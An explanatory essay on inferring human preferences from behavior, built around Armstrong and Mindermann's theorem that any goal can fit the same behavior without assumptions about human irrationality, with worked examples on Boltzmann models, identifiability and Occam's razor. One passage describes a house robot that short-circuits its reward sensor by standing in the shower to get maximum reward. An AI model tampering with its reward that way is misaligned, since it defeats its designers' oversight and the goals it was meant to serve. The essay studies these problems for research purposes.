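# Can an overseer choose among competing models of human irrationality from behavior alone?

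## What does an overseer need to infer, and what can it see?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists have done this for decades with purchases and job choices. AI researchers have pursued it since about 2000, hoping that a machine could learn a person's goals by watching them, without anyone having to write the goals down. This is difficult because people often act against their own goals, so what they do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. An overseer is whoever observes a person in order to learn and serve that person's goals, usually an AI system or its designer. The overseer sees only the resulting behavior.

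If someone signs up every Sunday for a running club's 6 a.m. runs but turns off the alarm every morning, at least three explanations fit this behavior.

- The person wants the run and gives in to sleep when the alarm rings. The mistake happens in the morning, and an alarm clock across the room or a friend at the door would help.
- The person wants the sleep and signs up to look good, because the other members read the list. Nothing has gone wrong here, and a friend at the door at ten to six is a nuisance.
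- The person misjudges on Sunday how tired the morning will be. Staying in bed is then the right choice at six o'clock and the sign-up is the mistake. A record of past mornings would help, or a run in the evening.

Gym attendance presents the same puzzle. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three US health clubs over three years. Members on a flat monthly fee of more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average, which put the price per expected visit above $17. A ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier found this hard to reconcile with standard assumptions about preferences and beliefs, but the attendance figures alone don't identify the cause. Members might overpay because they are too optimistic about future visits, or they might choose the flat fee on purpose so that each visit feels free.

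Signing up to exercise more may not reveal a wish to exercise more. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Someone who trusts their future self has no reason to take the conditional offer, yet 64%, 49% and 32% took it at the three thresholds, as if they wanted to exercise and knew they needed a push. But when the researchers offered $80 on condition of coming *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less, which no plan for self-control can explain. Carrera and colleagues attributed much of the take-up to noise in how people value such offers and to wrong beliefs about their own future behavior. When they showed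 members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits, fewer signed up to go more.

### Planner, reward and regret

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines the problem precisely, using the following terms. A *state*, s, is the situation at a given moment, such as an alarm ringing at six o'clock when the person has slept five hours. An *action*, a, is something the person can do in that state. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the person's action in every state, including states that never come up, so it is a complete description of their behavior. A *reward function*, R, describes what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each state.

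Between the want and the behavior stands the *planner*, p. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains everything about how the person gets from one to the other: intelligence, habit, bias, forgetfulness, false beliefs. In symbols,

p(R) = π.

Any pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is a *decomposition* of the policy. The three explanations of the alarm are three decompositions, each with its own planner and reward function, and all three produce the same π. In these terms, a model of human irrationality is a model of the planner p.

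Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the overseer already knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds to each action. Here, "behavior alone" means everything the person does or would do in any situation, with no assumption about why. Further observation would add nothing, since the overseer can already predict every action. The assumption is deliberately generous, so that if a question stays open, lack of data cannot be the reason.

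The cost of a wrong answer is *regret*, the value lost, by the person's true reward function, compared with the best available policy. Write V for the total reward that someone can expect from a state onward. The regret of following policy π from state s is then

Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s),

where V\* is the value under the best policy for R and V^π the value under the policy actually followed. Suppose a morning run is worth 2 to the person and a morning in bed is worth 1. An overseer that concludes the person wants sleep, and cancels the sign-ups, costs them 1 each morning and 5 over a working week. If the true values are the other way round, an overseer that drags the person out to run does the same damage. And because regret depends on the true R, which is the very thing in doubt, the overseer cannot calculate its own.

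### Why learn a goal instead of copying behavior?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function from observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. The obvious alternative to IRL is imitation, in which a system learns to reproduce the policy directly. Imitation has the advantage of needing no theory of the planner, but it also reproduces the planner's failings, so an assistant that copied the person in the example would learn to turn off alarms.

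Armstrong and Mindermann favor learning the goal when the system has to do better than the person, work in a new environment, or be interpretable. Goals are also hard to write by hand. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the example of a language model that should always speak politely. It is extremely hard to write a formula for politeness that a system cannot maximize in some unintended way, but the system can learn from demonstrations instead.

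The method works at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16% to 24%. But route choice is a favorable case, because most drivers probably prefer something close to the routes they take, and most intend to reach the place they are driving to.

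### The Boltzmann model and its blind spot

To infer R from π, an overseer has to assume something about the planner p. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms assume one of three simple planners: perfect optimization, Boltzmann rationality, or the closely related causal entropy maximization. All three describe the person as optimal, with at most some noise.

Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random errors. Let Q(s,a) be the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. Then

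P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a)),

so the probability of each action is its own exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the actions on offer. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Take the values from before, 2 for the run and 1 for bed. With β = 1 the two exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and the person runs on 73% of mornings. With β = 3 the figure is 95%. With β = 0 it is 50%, a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the better option.

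The same formula fits three different explanations of why a person's choices vary. Economists who study sequences of choices usually assume that people choose perfectly, but for private reasons that change from day to day and that the observer cannot see. Some IRL researchers treat the variation as mistakes, and others as a taste for varied behavior. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the hidden-reasons and taste-for-variety models give exactly the same choice probabilities, so no record of choices can separate them. Even in the textbook case, then, an overseer cannot tell from the data whether a departure from the usual choice was an error.

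This matters little when the departures are random. Suppose the person runs on 15 of 20 mornings, and the overseer, assuming β = 1, compares two hypotheses: the run is worth one unit more than bed, or bed is worth one unit more than the run. Each run multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by e, about 2.7, and each lie-in divides them by the same amount. Together, the 20 mornings multiply the odds by e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, so the overseer favors the first hypothesis and treats the five lie-ins as noise.

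The person in the example turns off the alarm all 20 times. Every observation now favors the hypothesis that they prefer bed, and the odds for it reach 148 to 1 after five mornings and about 485 million to 1 after twenty. No value of β makes these observations likely if the run is better, because a Boltzmann chooser would then stay in bed at most half the time, and twenty lie-ins in a row would have a probability below one in a million. An overseer using this model on someone who wants to run but always gives in will become more confident in the wrong answer every day.

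The difficulty comes from *systematic bias*, which pushes a person's choices away from their own goals in a consistent direction and so does not average out. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict that person's smoking very well and still miss what they value. The paper also simulates an agent that eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for noise infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café visit as an accident. The paper's own model allows that the agent may give in to nearby temptations, and it assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. That probability is only slightly above one half and depends on the prior assumption about how noisy the agent is, but it means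 the two models favor opposite conclusions from the same three meals.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows that the blind spot also appears when the observer already knows the person's goal. Suppose a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. The standard Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's choice as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, so four days of route A count as evidence of a habit, and their model predicts route A. This corrects the forecast for an observer who knows what the walker wants, but the overseer in the alarm example doesn't know what the person wants.

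*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that systems that learn from human feedback still usually use one fixed β and treat every deviation as uniform random noise. More data does not help when the assumed planner is wrong, a mismatch known as *misspecification*. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a mild case in which the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the task or has a different level of randomness from the one the learner assumes. The learner's estimate settles at a fixed distance from the truth, and "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

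### Three kinds of ambiguity

A reward function is *identifiable* if the available data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. It can fail to be identifiable for three reasons, only one of which is a lasting problem for the overseer.

**Rescaling.** Multiplying every reward by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change the best policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in dollars or cents. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places represent the same preferences as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. In the Boltzmann formula, only the product of β and Q matters, so doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. An overseer that gets the scale wrong will still rank the person's options correctly and give the right help.

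**Too few environments.** Amin and Singh describe an agent on a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but not enough to justify a detour. Both hypotheses predict the same movements until someone moves the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is 11 or more steps away and y is 4 or fewer, it must value y, and the distances indicate roughly how much.

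The same gap opens when the overseer knows that the person follows the Boltzmann rule. Attach an arbitrary bonus Φ to every state. Let the person collect it on acting there and pay, at the rate γ by which they discount the future, for the expected bonus of the state that comes next:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)].

Along any path, the added rewards cancel except for the first term, which is the same whatever the person does, so behavior does not change. Kang shows that in a single known environment the reward is identifiable only up to such a term. The difference can matter when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose learned reward mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic flows, so it may do well in the city and fail on country roads.

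Observing behavior in varied environments can solve this problem if the planner is known. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that observing one expert in one environment is not enough to identify the reward. It also gives conditions under which observing experts in at least two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments freely, and show that the observer can then recover the reward to any chosen precision with a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For the planner, Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, while the 2022 paper assumes a particular form of noisy optimality, which it acknowledges real people do not follow.

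**Unknown rationality** is the kind of ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann added to the other two, and the alarm example is a case of it. Suppose the overseer changes the environment, which worked on the grid. The club hides its sign-up list, and the person stops signing up. Vanity would explain this, but so would wanting to run and only getting round to signing up when others are watching. Each new situation adds a fact about the policy, but the same reward can still fit if the overseer assumes a different planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without some assumption about the planner, this is true of any reward function, and that the regret from acting on the wrong one can be close to the worst possible.

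Research has concentrated on the other two. Rawat and Rust survey about four decades of work in economics and machine learning and find relatively little on how to infer the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on how to tell whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimize or from a false belief. In the alarm example, that is the difference between a friend at the door and a record of past mornings.

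## Why can any goal be made to fit the same behavior?

The claim that behavior is compatible with any goal whatsoever sounds too strong, but the proof takes two sentences. It is Theorem 1 in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π, which completes the proof.

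Armstrong and Mindermann call this the *indifferent* planner. In the running-club example, it describes someone who would sign up on Sunday and turn off the alarm on Monday no matter what they wanted. They could love running, hate it or have no opinion, and the overseer would see the same behavior.

The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads the planner to that policy. So an overseer that commits to one planner will nearly always find a reward that fits the behavior, even if the planner is wrong. Rawat and Rust point out that a trivial reward, the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action, fits any observed behavior perfectly. Suppose someone stays in bed on 95% of mornings and goes for a run on the other 5%. The trivial reward is −0.05 for bed and −3.00 for the run, and the Boltzmann formula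 with β = 1 turns these numbers back into 95% and 5%. Since the same method works for anyone, a perfect fit is no evidence that the reward is correct.

More data can't help, because the overseer already has the whole policy.

Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, makes the same point with a simple machine. It presses button 0 until an outsider flips a switch, then presses button 1 until the outsider flips it back. Perhaps the machine wants button 0 pressed, and the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants button 1 pressed, and the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys. All three readings fit, even though we know everything the machine does.

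A commenter under the original version of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* asked why we shouldn't say that the machine has no values, since a pen also changes its behavior when someone presses a button and nobody attributes goals to a pen. Armstrong replied that many human values are like the machine's, swayed by influences that people can't confidently sort into relevant and irrelevant. The commenter may well be right about the machine, but the objection doesn't help the overseer, who now has to consider that some of a person's behavior might reflect no goal at all.

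### Counting the planners

The result doesn't depend on the indifferent planner, which looks like a trick because hardly anyone's behavior is wholly independent of what they want. A small example with two states shows this. On Sunday evening, a person can sign up or not, and on Monday at six, they can get up or stay in bed.

- There are 2 × 2 = 4 policies.
- A reward function gives +1 or −1 to each of the four combinations of state and action, so there are 2⁴ = 16 reward functions.
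- A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, about 4.3 billion.

The overseer observes one policy, which is to sign up and then stay in bed. A planner fits this behavior with a given reward function if it assigns the observed policy to that function. It can assign any of the four policies to each of the other 15 reward functions, so 4¹⁵ planners, about 1.07 billion, fit for each of the 16 reward functions. Banning the indifferent planner would remove only one of these candidates, and the same one for every reward function.

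Now suppose the overseer considers all planners equally likely. The probability of the observed policy, given any particular reward function, is

P(π|R) = 4¹⁵ / 4¹⁶ = 1/4.

By Bayes' rule, the overseer's belief after seeing the policy is

P(R|π) = P(π|R) P(R) / P(π) = (1/4) P(R) / (1/4) = P(R).

An overseer that started 70% confident that the person wants to run is still 70% confident after learning everything the person would ever do. The Boltzmann overseer reached odds of 485 million to 1 after twenty mornings only because it had fixed the planner in advance.

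The general formula shows where the missing piece goes:

P(π|R) = Σₚ P(π|R,p) P(p).

Armstrong and Mindermann note that the left-hand side is undefined without P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. One option is to treat all planners as equally likely, but this is not very plausible, since it gives someone who pursues their goals sensibly no more weight than someone who acts on them at random. The next section examines another option, favoring simple explanations.

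### What a wrong goal can cost

An overseer that can't identify the goal might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under every possible goal. A theorem about faulty sensors limits how well this can work. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot might distrust that reading and bake cakes instead. But if it can assume nothing about how the sensor fails, the reward for baking cakes could equally be the false one, and standing in the shower could be good.

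Everitt and colleagues prove that, whatever such a robot does, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to people. The person's behavior replaces the sensor readings, and the planner replaces the fault that distorts them. A conference reviewer of their paper thought this transfer took little work and advised them to emphasize their result about simplicity more.

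In symbols, with π now standing for the overseer's own policy,

max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ · (the largest regret of any policy under any R).

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. By Theorem 1, both fit the person's behavior. Suppose the overseer's policy earns V under R, where the best policy would earn V_max and the worst V_min. Its regret is V_max − V. Under −R, the same policy earns −V and the best policy would earn −V_min, so the regret is V − V_min. The two regrets add up to V_max − V_min whatever the overseer does, so at least one of them is at least half that sum. Choosing the R with the largest gap between V_max and V_min gives the bound.

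The problem arises even in a single choice between two options, A and B. One is worth +1 to the person and the other −1, and the overseer doesn't know which is which.

| Overseer's choice | Regret if A is worth +1 | Regret if B is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 1 |

The largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected regret of 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case. An overseer therefore gets the best guarantee by ignoring everything it knows about the person. If it infers a goal and commits to it, it risks a regret of 2. Doing nothing carries the same risk, because if every reward function is possible, one of them gives −1 to doing nothing and +1 to something else.

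This is a bound on the worst case, which may be very unlikely. If the overseer had good reason to be 99% sure that A is the better option, choosing A would have an expected regret of only 0.02. But that reason would have to rest partly on something other than behavior.

Everitt and colleagues list IRL among the possible solutions to the robot's problem, because a robot that watches a supervisor no longer depends on its own sensor alone. They reason that if the supervisor picks one action over another, the states that follow the chosen action must be worth at least as much as those that would have followed the other. This solves the robot's problem by assuming a planner for the supervisor, but that assumption is in dispute here.

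### "Is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless a further premise connects the two. In their comparison, behavior is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the planner is the connecting premise. For example, a friend can't conclude from someone staying in bed every morning whether knocking on the door would do them a favor. The friend should stay away if people generally do what is best for them, but should probably knock if people generally give in to temptation at six in the morning.

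The comparison with Hume is a little loose. He was writing about moral claims, whereas what a person wants may be an ordinary psychological fact that is hard to observe. If so, Theorem 1 is about weak evidence, not values. The comparison fits better when the overseer calls a lie-in a *mistake*, because a mistake is a departure from some standard, and a list of what the person did doesn't include the standard. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call the missing premises *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

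### Christiano's "easy" problem

In 2015, two years before the proof, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a more practical route. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, an overseer has unlimited computing power and a human's complete policy, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. The problem is "easy" because it removes every obstacle that better engineering could remove, but Christiano still considered it wide open.

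Christiano argued that machine learning normally improves a model by making it more accurate, which is the wrong target here. A perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate them. To do better than the person, the overseer has to know which parts of their behavior to keep and which to discard, and that requires a model of their errors. He wrote, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." In the counting example, about 17 billion pairs of planner and reward function predict the observed policy perfectly, so predictive accuracy can't rank them.

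Christiano doubted that anyone could easily write down the realistic planners. If he is right, an overseer can't easily get around Theorem 1 by dismissing most of its billions of planners as absurd and considering only the realistic ones. Human decisions come out of a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and he suspected that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as describing human behavior completely. Asking what the brain is optimizing wouldn't help either, because the likeliest principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their goals.

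He made an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. Tasks like designing a city or running a company fall outside this exception, and they are where an AI system would most need to do better than the people it learned from.

### How much has to be assumed?

Theorem 1 rules out inference without any assumptions about the planner, but it leaves open how far an overseer could get with weak ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wants and failings all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to them as much as to a machine, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

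Readers of Armstrong's informal version disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that there are plenty of natural assumptions, and that needing some is not a strong argument against IRL. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to rule out any reward function on which he preferred the stabbing. Armstrong agreed that excluding particular reward functions is easy, but he thought that a very large number of bad ones would survive, and that adding examples until only the right one remained would amount to writing it by hand. He added that he wanted to make IRL work, not abandon it. In *other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, he guesses that an overseer probably needs only a few assumptions, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. The theorem doesn't establish how many are needed.

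In a variation on the counting example, a weak assumption about the person's rationality is enough to choose between reward functions, given enough behavior. Suppose the overseer gives a 10% probability to the person being a perfect optimizer and spreads the other 90% evenly over all planners. If the two states are separate choices, the observed policy has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 under the reward function on which both of the person's actions are right, and 0.225 under the one on which both are wrong. That shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.4. With twenty such states there are about a million policies, and the same 10% shifts the odds by a factor of about 117,000. But the overseer would conclude that the person's actions were right whatever they were, including turning off the alarm. Had it given the 10% to a person who always picks the worse option, it would have become just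 as confident that the actions were wrong.

How much an overseer can learn from behavior also depends on which assumption it makes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that a person who is still learning has an average regret that shrinks toward zero with practice. The overseer can then infer the person's preferred action in each state, but in general not how they rank the other actions. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, it can bound its error on the whole reward function, and the bound depends on how often the person visited each state. Under either assumption, the overseer will be wrong about the goal of someone who wants to run but never learns to get up.

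Another option is to learn the planner from cases where the goal is already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that behavior alone is not enough, and train a model on examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind them. The model then infers rewards from new behavior without an explicit theory of the planner. It scored close to the maximum on an existing benchmark of flawed behavior, and in simulated robot tasks it coped with arbitrarily bad demonstrations. The normative assumption is now in the training data, because someone has to know what the demonstrators wanted. In a robot simulation, the researchers set the goal themselves. In a driving study that Schwarzer and colleagues cite, the researchers estimated drivers' expertise by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable. New behavior must also come from the same kind of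 demonstrator as the training examples, so a model trained on people who get up when they want to would misread the person in the alarm example.

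## Does favoring the simplest explanation pick out the right one?

Occam's razor is the principle that, of the explanations that fit the evidence, the simplest deserves the most belief. An overseer that treats all planners as equally likely learns nothing about the person's goal, so favoring simpler explanations is an obvious next step. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the razor still ranks absurd explanations near the top. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation ranks well below the absurd ones, and critics have found gaps in that argument.

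### Simplicity as program length

To calculate with the razor, an overseer needs a numerical measure of simplicity. The most general one is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because no program that outputs them is likely to be much shorter than a list of the results. The overseer then gives each explanation a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the probability.

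Favoring simplicity usually gets around "no free lunch" theorems such as Theorem 1, which show that no method of learning beats any other if every possible world is equally likely. After 0101010101, for example, as many strings continue with 1 as with 0, so someone who considers all strings equally likely can't predict the next digit. But a program that keeps alternating is shorter than one that alternates for ten digits and then breaks the pattern, because the second program must also specify where to stop alternating. Weighting by simplicity therefore favors 0 as the next digit. Armstrong and Mindermann applied the same remedy to planners and rewards, but it didn't work.

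### Three absurd explanations that always fit

For any policy π, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions that fit it perfectly but give the overseer no useful information. These *degenerate pairs* therefore exist for the person who signs up for the run on Sunday and stays in bed on Monday.

The simplest model to describe is of a person who wants nothing. Every action has a reward of 0, and the planner is the indifferent planner from the proof of Theorem 1, which returns the policy π whatever the reward.

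The next explanation is that the person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action that π prescribes in each state and 0 to any other. The planner is *greedy*, meaning it picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state.

The last is a person who wants the opposite. The reward function is −R_π, and the planner is anti-greedy, meaning it always picks the action with the lowest reward. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior is the same again.

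| Explanation | Sign up | Don't sign up | Get up | Stay in bed | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Returns π regardless |
| Wants exactly this | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Wants the opposite | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest reward |

An overseer that accepted the pair in which the person wants nothing would have no reason to do anything for them. If it accepted the pair in which they want to sign up and then stay in bed, it would help them keep doing both. If it accepted the pair in which they want the opposite, it would cancel the sign-up on Sunday and make them get up on Monday.

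### What Propositions 7 and 8 prove

According to Proposition 7, the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs that fit the behavior. The proof starts with the shortest program for any pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function produces π. A few more instructions turn π into the no-wants pair, whose planner ignores the reward and returns π, and whose rewards are all zero. The greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares the actions and keeps the best one, and R_π needs only a check of whether an action matches π. The third pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair. So each degenerate pair has a program only slightly longer than the shortest one.

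How much longer depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every other pair takes millions of characters. A pair's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the languages, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if the conversions just described, together with the sign flip below, never add more than c bits to a pair's complexity. In such a language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest pair. They don't calculate c for any actual language, and they leave the question of how low c must be to intuition.

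The size of c matters because the prior falls so quickly. If c is 200, a pair that counts as "among the simplest" could still be 2²⁰⁰ times less probable than the simplest one. In the version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to a conference, the number of pairs that could be simpler than the degenerate ones grew exponentially with the constant, and one reviewer made a similar complaint and asked for an upper bound. Another reviewer objected that the complexity penalties in existing IRL methods perform well enough in practice, even though they don't guarantee the true reward. That argument holds only when the aim is to match an expert's behavior, and the wants-exactly-this pair also does that perfectly.

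Proposition 8 concerns the sensible pair itself. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward function as if it were its negative:

−p(R) = p(−R).

Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so if (p, R) fits the behavior, (−p, −R) fits it too. Converting one pair into the other takes only two minus signs, so they have nearly the same complexity. For example, (p, R) might describe a person who wants to run and plans to, but gives in to the urge to stay in bed at six in the morning. Then (−p, −R) would describe a person who hates running and plans against their own wishes, except at six in the morning, when a lapse happens to keep them in bed.

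Two models that explain the same behavior with opposite goals can differ in complexity by a few bits, but that difference comes from the programming language rather than the person. Control engineers often write programs that minimize a cost, where an economist would maximize a reward. Someone who read the engineer's cost table as a reward function would conclude that the machine acts to get as little reward as possible. The program is just as short either way. If a language makes minimizing slightly shorter to write than maximizing, an overseer that relies on program length could get the person's goal backwards for that reason alone.

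### Patches and running time

Penalizing only complicated rewards or only complicated planners doesn't help, because the no-wants pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an overseer could explain some situations with the no-wants pair and the rest with the wants-exactly-this pair, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. A designer could ban that mixture, but others like it would remain.

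A more principled fix takes running time into account. People act within seconds, so an explanation that needs an astronomical amount of computation probably doesn't describe how they choose their actions. The pair in which a person wants to do exactly what they do also looks wasteful, because the greedy planner has to compute ten rewards to find the best of ten actions, and computing each one means running π again.

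Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. Both add the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward. One then adds the running time t, and the other adds only its logarithm:

KT = length(p) + length(R) + t

Kt = length(p) + length(R) + log t.

Running π ten times instead of once adds about 3.3 bits on the logarithmic measure, which is negligible. The increase could be prohibitive on the other measure, because if π takes a million steps, the nine extra runs add nine million.

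Proposition 10 shows that the no-wants pair survives under both measures, since its planner doesn't use the reward and runs in about the same time as π. For the two greedy pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann need an extra assumption, that a planner can read the source code of the reward function. A modified greedy planner then checks whether the code has the form "run this policy and give 1 for a match" and, if so, runs the policy once and returns the result. It gives the same answers as the ordinary greedy planner without the tenfold waste of computation. The paper only sketches this proof, but the no-wants pair doesn't need the extra assumption and is enough to show that the patch fails.

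### Is the sensible explanation really more complex?

These propositions would matter little if the simplest pair were also a reasonable one, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair is not close to the simplest pairs that fit the behavior (Conjecture 9). They give three informal arguments for this rather than a proof. A proof would need an exact definition of "reasonable", and anyone who had one could simply search for a pair that met it.

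Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human irrationality is more complicated than it feels. A full planner has to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what each person will pay for each product. They compare this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless, such as reading a social situation, can be extremely hard to program. They are probably right, but this shows only that the sensible pair is complex. The conjecture requires it to be more complex than its rivals, and those are complex too, because every pair that fits has to reproduce all the complexity of human behavior.

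They also argue that people disagree about which choices are irrational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgments, so choosing one sensible pair takes information that the behavior doesn't contain. The argument has some force, but the amount of missing information may be small. If a thousand sensible pairs fit the behavior equally well, choosing one takes only about ten bits. The overseer may not even need to choose if all thousand would lead it to give roughly the same help.

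Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that philosophers and economists have searched for a simple way to get from behavior to preferences and have not found one. The most explicit attempt, the economic theory of revealed preference, assumes that people are rational. They call this record indicative but not a proof, and even "indicative" may be too strong, because no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general and nobody has searched through all short programs for one that reproduces a person's behavior. Physicists are still searching for the basic laws of nature too, and few people take this as evidence that the laws are complicated.

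### The case against the conjecture

Critics of the conjecture hypothesize instead that the sensible pair is the shortest way to produce the behavior. A single want can explain thousands of actions, so the best way to compress a complete record of a person's life might well be to write down what the person wants and how they pursue it. If so, the shortest program for π calculates p(R), with the sensible p and R. The degenerate pairs are built from π, so they would contain the sensible pair plus some extra code, and an overseer that searched programs in order of length would reach the sensible pair first.

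This is consistent with Proposition 7, which places the complexity of the degenerate pairs within c bits of the simplest pair's but does not identify the simplest pair.

The critics add that the argument would prove too much, because it applies equally well to physics. A physical theory combines laws L with initial conditions C to produce the history of the world, E, so that L(C) = E. Here too, degenerate pairs are easy to construct. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law that E happens, or they could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. Both pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest true theory, for the same reason as before. The true theory is complicated, and it covers not only the history but also what would have happened if things had started differently. Yet most people who accept Occam's razor still expect it to lead physicists to the true laws.

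The sign flip has a counterpart in physics. Physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative without changing any prediction. Occam's razor can't choose between the two conventions, but nobody concludes from this that it fails in physics.

These comparisons are good, but they stop applying once the overseer uses R without the planner. Swapping the charges is harmless because physicists use the theory as a whole, and the two changes cancel out. When the overseer maximizes R alone, nothing cancels the minus sign, so the overseer would harm the person as efficiently as it could have helped them.

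Physicists also see the same laws at work from many starting points. If someone proposes that the only law is "E happens", a physicist can run a new experiment. The proponent then has to add the result by hand, while the ordinary laws already cover it. The overseer sees one person with one reward function. It never sees the same planner working on a different reward, which it would need to separate the planner from the reward in the same way.

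### The missing map of mistakes

Armstrong's answer to the critics is that a sensible pair has to encode something that the degenerate pairs leave out: which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad each one is. Anyone who has p and R can calculate this map of mistakes, because it is simply the person's regret in every state,

b(s) = Reg(p(R), R)(s).

For a real person, the map is complicated. Staying in bed might be a serious mistake on most Mondays, a small one in heavy rain, and no mistake at all with a fever. The map is trivial for the degenerate pairs: the person with no wants and the person who wants exactly what they do never make a mistake, and the person who wants the opposite makes the worst possible mistake every time. The sensible pair must therefore be about as long as the shortest program that outputs both the behavior and the map. In *Preferences and biases, the information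 argument*, Armstrong likewise argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy does, so an overseer can't derive them from the policy alone.

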